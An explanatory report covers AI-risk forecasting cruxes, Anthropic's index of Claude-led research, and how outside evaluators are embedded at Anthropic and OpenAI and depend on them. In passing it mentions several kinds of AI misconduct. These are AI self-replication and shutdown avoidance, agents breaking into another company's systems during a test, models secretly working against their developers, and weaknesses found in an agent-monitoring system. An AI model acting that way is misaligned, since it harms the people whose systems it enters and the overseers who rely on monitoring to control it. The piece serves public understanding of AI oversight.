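The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The best crux for reducing the disagreement between the sides was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair, one person from each side, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

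The expected change is small because the sceptics thought such a finding was unlikely. Karger told Rodriguez that they gave it only about a 1 percent chance, but that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The concerned group would also learn a lot from whether two major powers went to war by 2030. Karger suggested that such a war could set off a race to build AI.

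Most of the other questions that mattered to one side mattered less to the other. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about whether researchers could control advanced systems. The sceptics looked for evidence of lethal new technologies or of AI systems actually seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, though often debated, were not strong cruxes for either group.

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to broader views about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones when they arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues also mention motivated cognition as a possible influence, but could not isolate it. One of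 the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. People might follow their peers out of loyalty, or because a change of mind among people they trust suggests that something important has happened.

The project is more useful for setting priorities than the lack of convergence suggests. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and their main disagreement with the concerned group was about timing. A funder who saw only the estimates for 2100 might miss this and think that the sceptics considered AI harmless. The agreement is limited, because the longer question also counted outcomes less final than extinction, such as AI halving the human population or making most people miserable. Still, a funder could reasonably conclude that both sides would support some work on controlling AI but disagreed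 about how urgent it was.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) presents the project in a peer-reviewed journal as a study of the limits of this kind of collaboration. Another good follow-up would be to ask the same 22 people for their estimates again. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. That isn't the finding described in the METR question, but it is the sort of real demonstration that the sceptics had said would shift their views. If their estimates haven't changed at all, they should be able to explain why the break-in didn't count.

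### Anthropic's measure of its own progress

AI companies often supply both the facts about their systems and the judgments based on them. In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads." The company put the share at 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic noted that it used its own models to make the ratings.

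A rating model that gives Claude too much credit could inflate such a figure considerably. Suppose Claude led 8 percent of the work, and the model correctly counted all of that but also credited Claude with a fifth of the rest. The index would be 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.2, or about 26 percent.

But equally generous ratings would have produced a figure of at least 20 percent in February. If Anthropic used the same rater on similar tasks in both months, a constant bias can't explain the rise, though a growing one could. By August the tasks may have been longer, with people and models taking turns, which would have made it harder to tell who was leading. Anthropic could check for this by having outside researchers rate a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing the model's ratings.

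The 26 percent figure is also easy to overinterpret. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. That is consistent with the 26 percent figure. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

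METR, an outside group, had already reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on evidence from an earlier review. For that earlier review, METR had seen passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Because the public report was about to change, METR (2026) released both reviews and listed the differences, so readers could compare its opinions.

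Zvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, was entitled to request an outside review of the August report but had not. In October and November, METR nevertheless published reviews of two of that report's sections, including the one on automated research.

### What became of the promise to embed evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Earlier promises of this kind had mixed results. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reported that leading companies agreed in 2023 to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had given the institute any model before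 release.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator in 2026 was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

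In October Anthropic gave METR much broader access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticize in public. Other evaluators got less favorable terms. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needed Anthropic's approval to publish.

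Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic expects evaluators to be independent, for example by owning no Anthropic shares and taking no money from the company. METR may meet that standard, but Accenture seems unlikely to.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study bad behaviour in one large training run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's own tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will mostly help OpenAI's researchers by analyzing the inner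 workings of models. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

By late November, then, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, and OpenAI had begun a narrower trial.

### Evaluators who need access

An evaluator who upsets an AI company may lose access to its models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes a disclosure in which METR acknowledged this. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it said it has an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them because it wants to see their unreleased models and uses some of their products without paying the full cost. It also shares a building with some AI company employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. METR (2026) reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need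 the companies' money, but it still needs their permission to see unreleased models.

Moore's auditors approved a company's accounts more often merely because they imagined that it had hired them. An evaluator with a desk at the company, friends in the next office and hopes of returning has more reason than they did to be lenient. But excluding everyone with ties to the companies would leave few people who could do the job. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that checks the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies.

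Companies can also influence the results by choosing the evaluators, even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose ten are available, and five of them would find a certain fault 80 percent of the time, while the other five would find it 40 percent of the time. A company that chose one at random would have a 60 percent chance of learning about the fault. If it chose again from those who had caused it the least trouble, and those were the less thorough five, the chance would fall to 40 percent.

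Time limits can have a similar effect. An unbiased evaluator with too little time can miss what a mildly biased one would find with more. SecureBio reported that OpenAI had agreed to give it five working days before release with Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. It got four, and cut back what it tested. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days.

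Employees need to be able to talk to evaluators too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Apollo's agreement bars it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

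That last condition is valuable because it shows readers the limits of the evidence. METR did something similar when it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from the exceptions it notes, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

A law could make evaluators less dependent on the companies they evaluate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that companies hold all the bargaining power, and that governments should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. The European Union's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them. A regulator could also choose the evaluators and pay them from a fee charged to every company, so that evaluators wouldn't lose access or income for writing a harsh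 report.

METR has so far kept its access to Anthropic after publishing some unwelcome findings. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. Seven months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. But a company can fix weaknesses like these and be glad somebody found them. It would find it harder to welcome back an evaluator who had reported that it broke a promise or should not release its next model.
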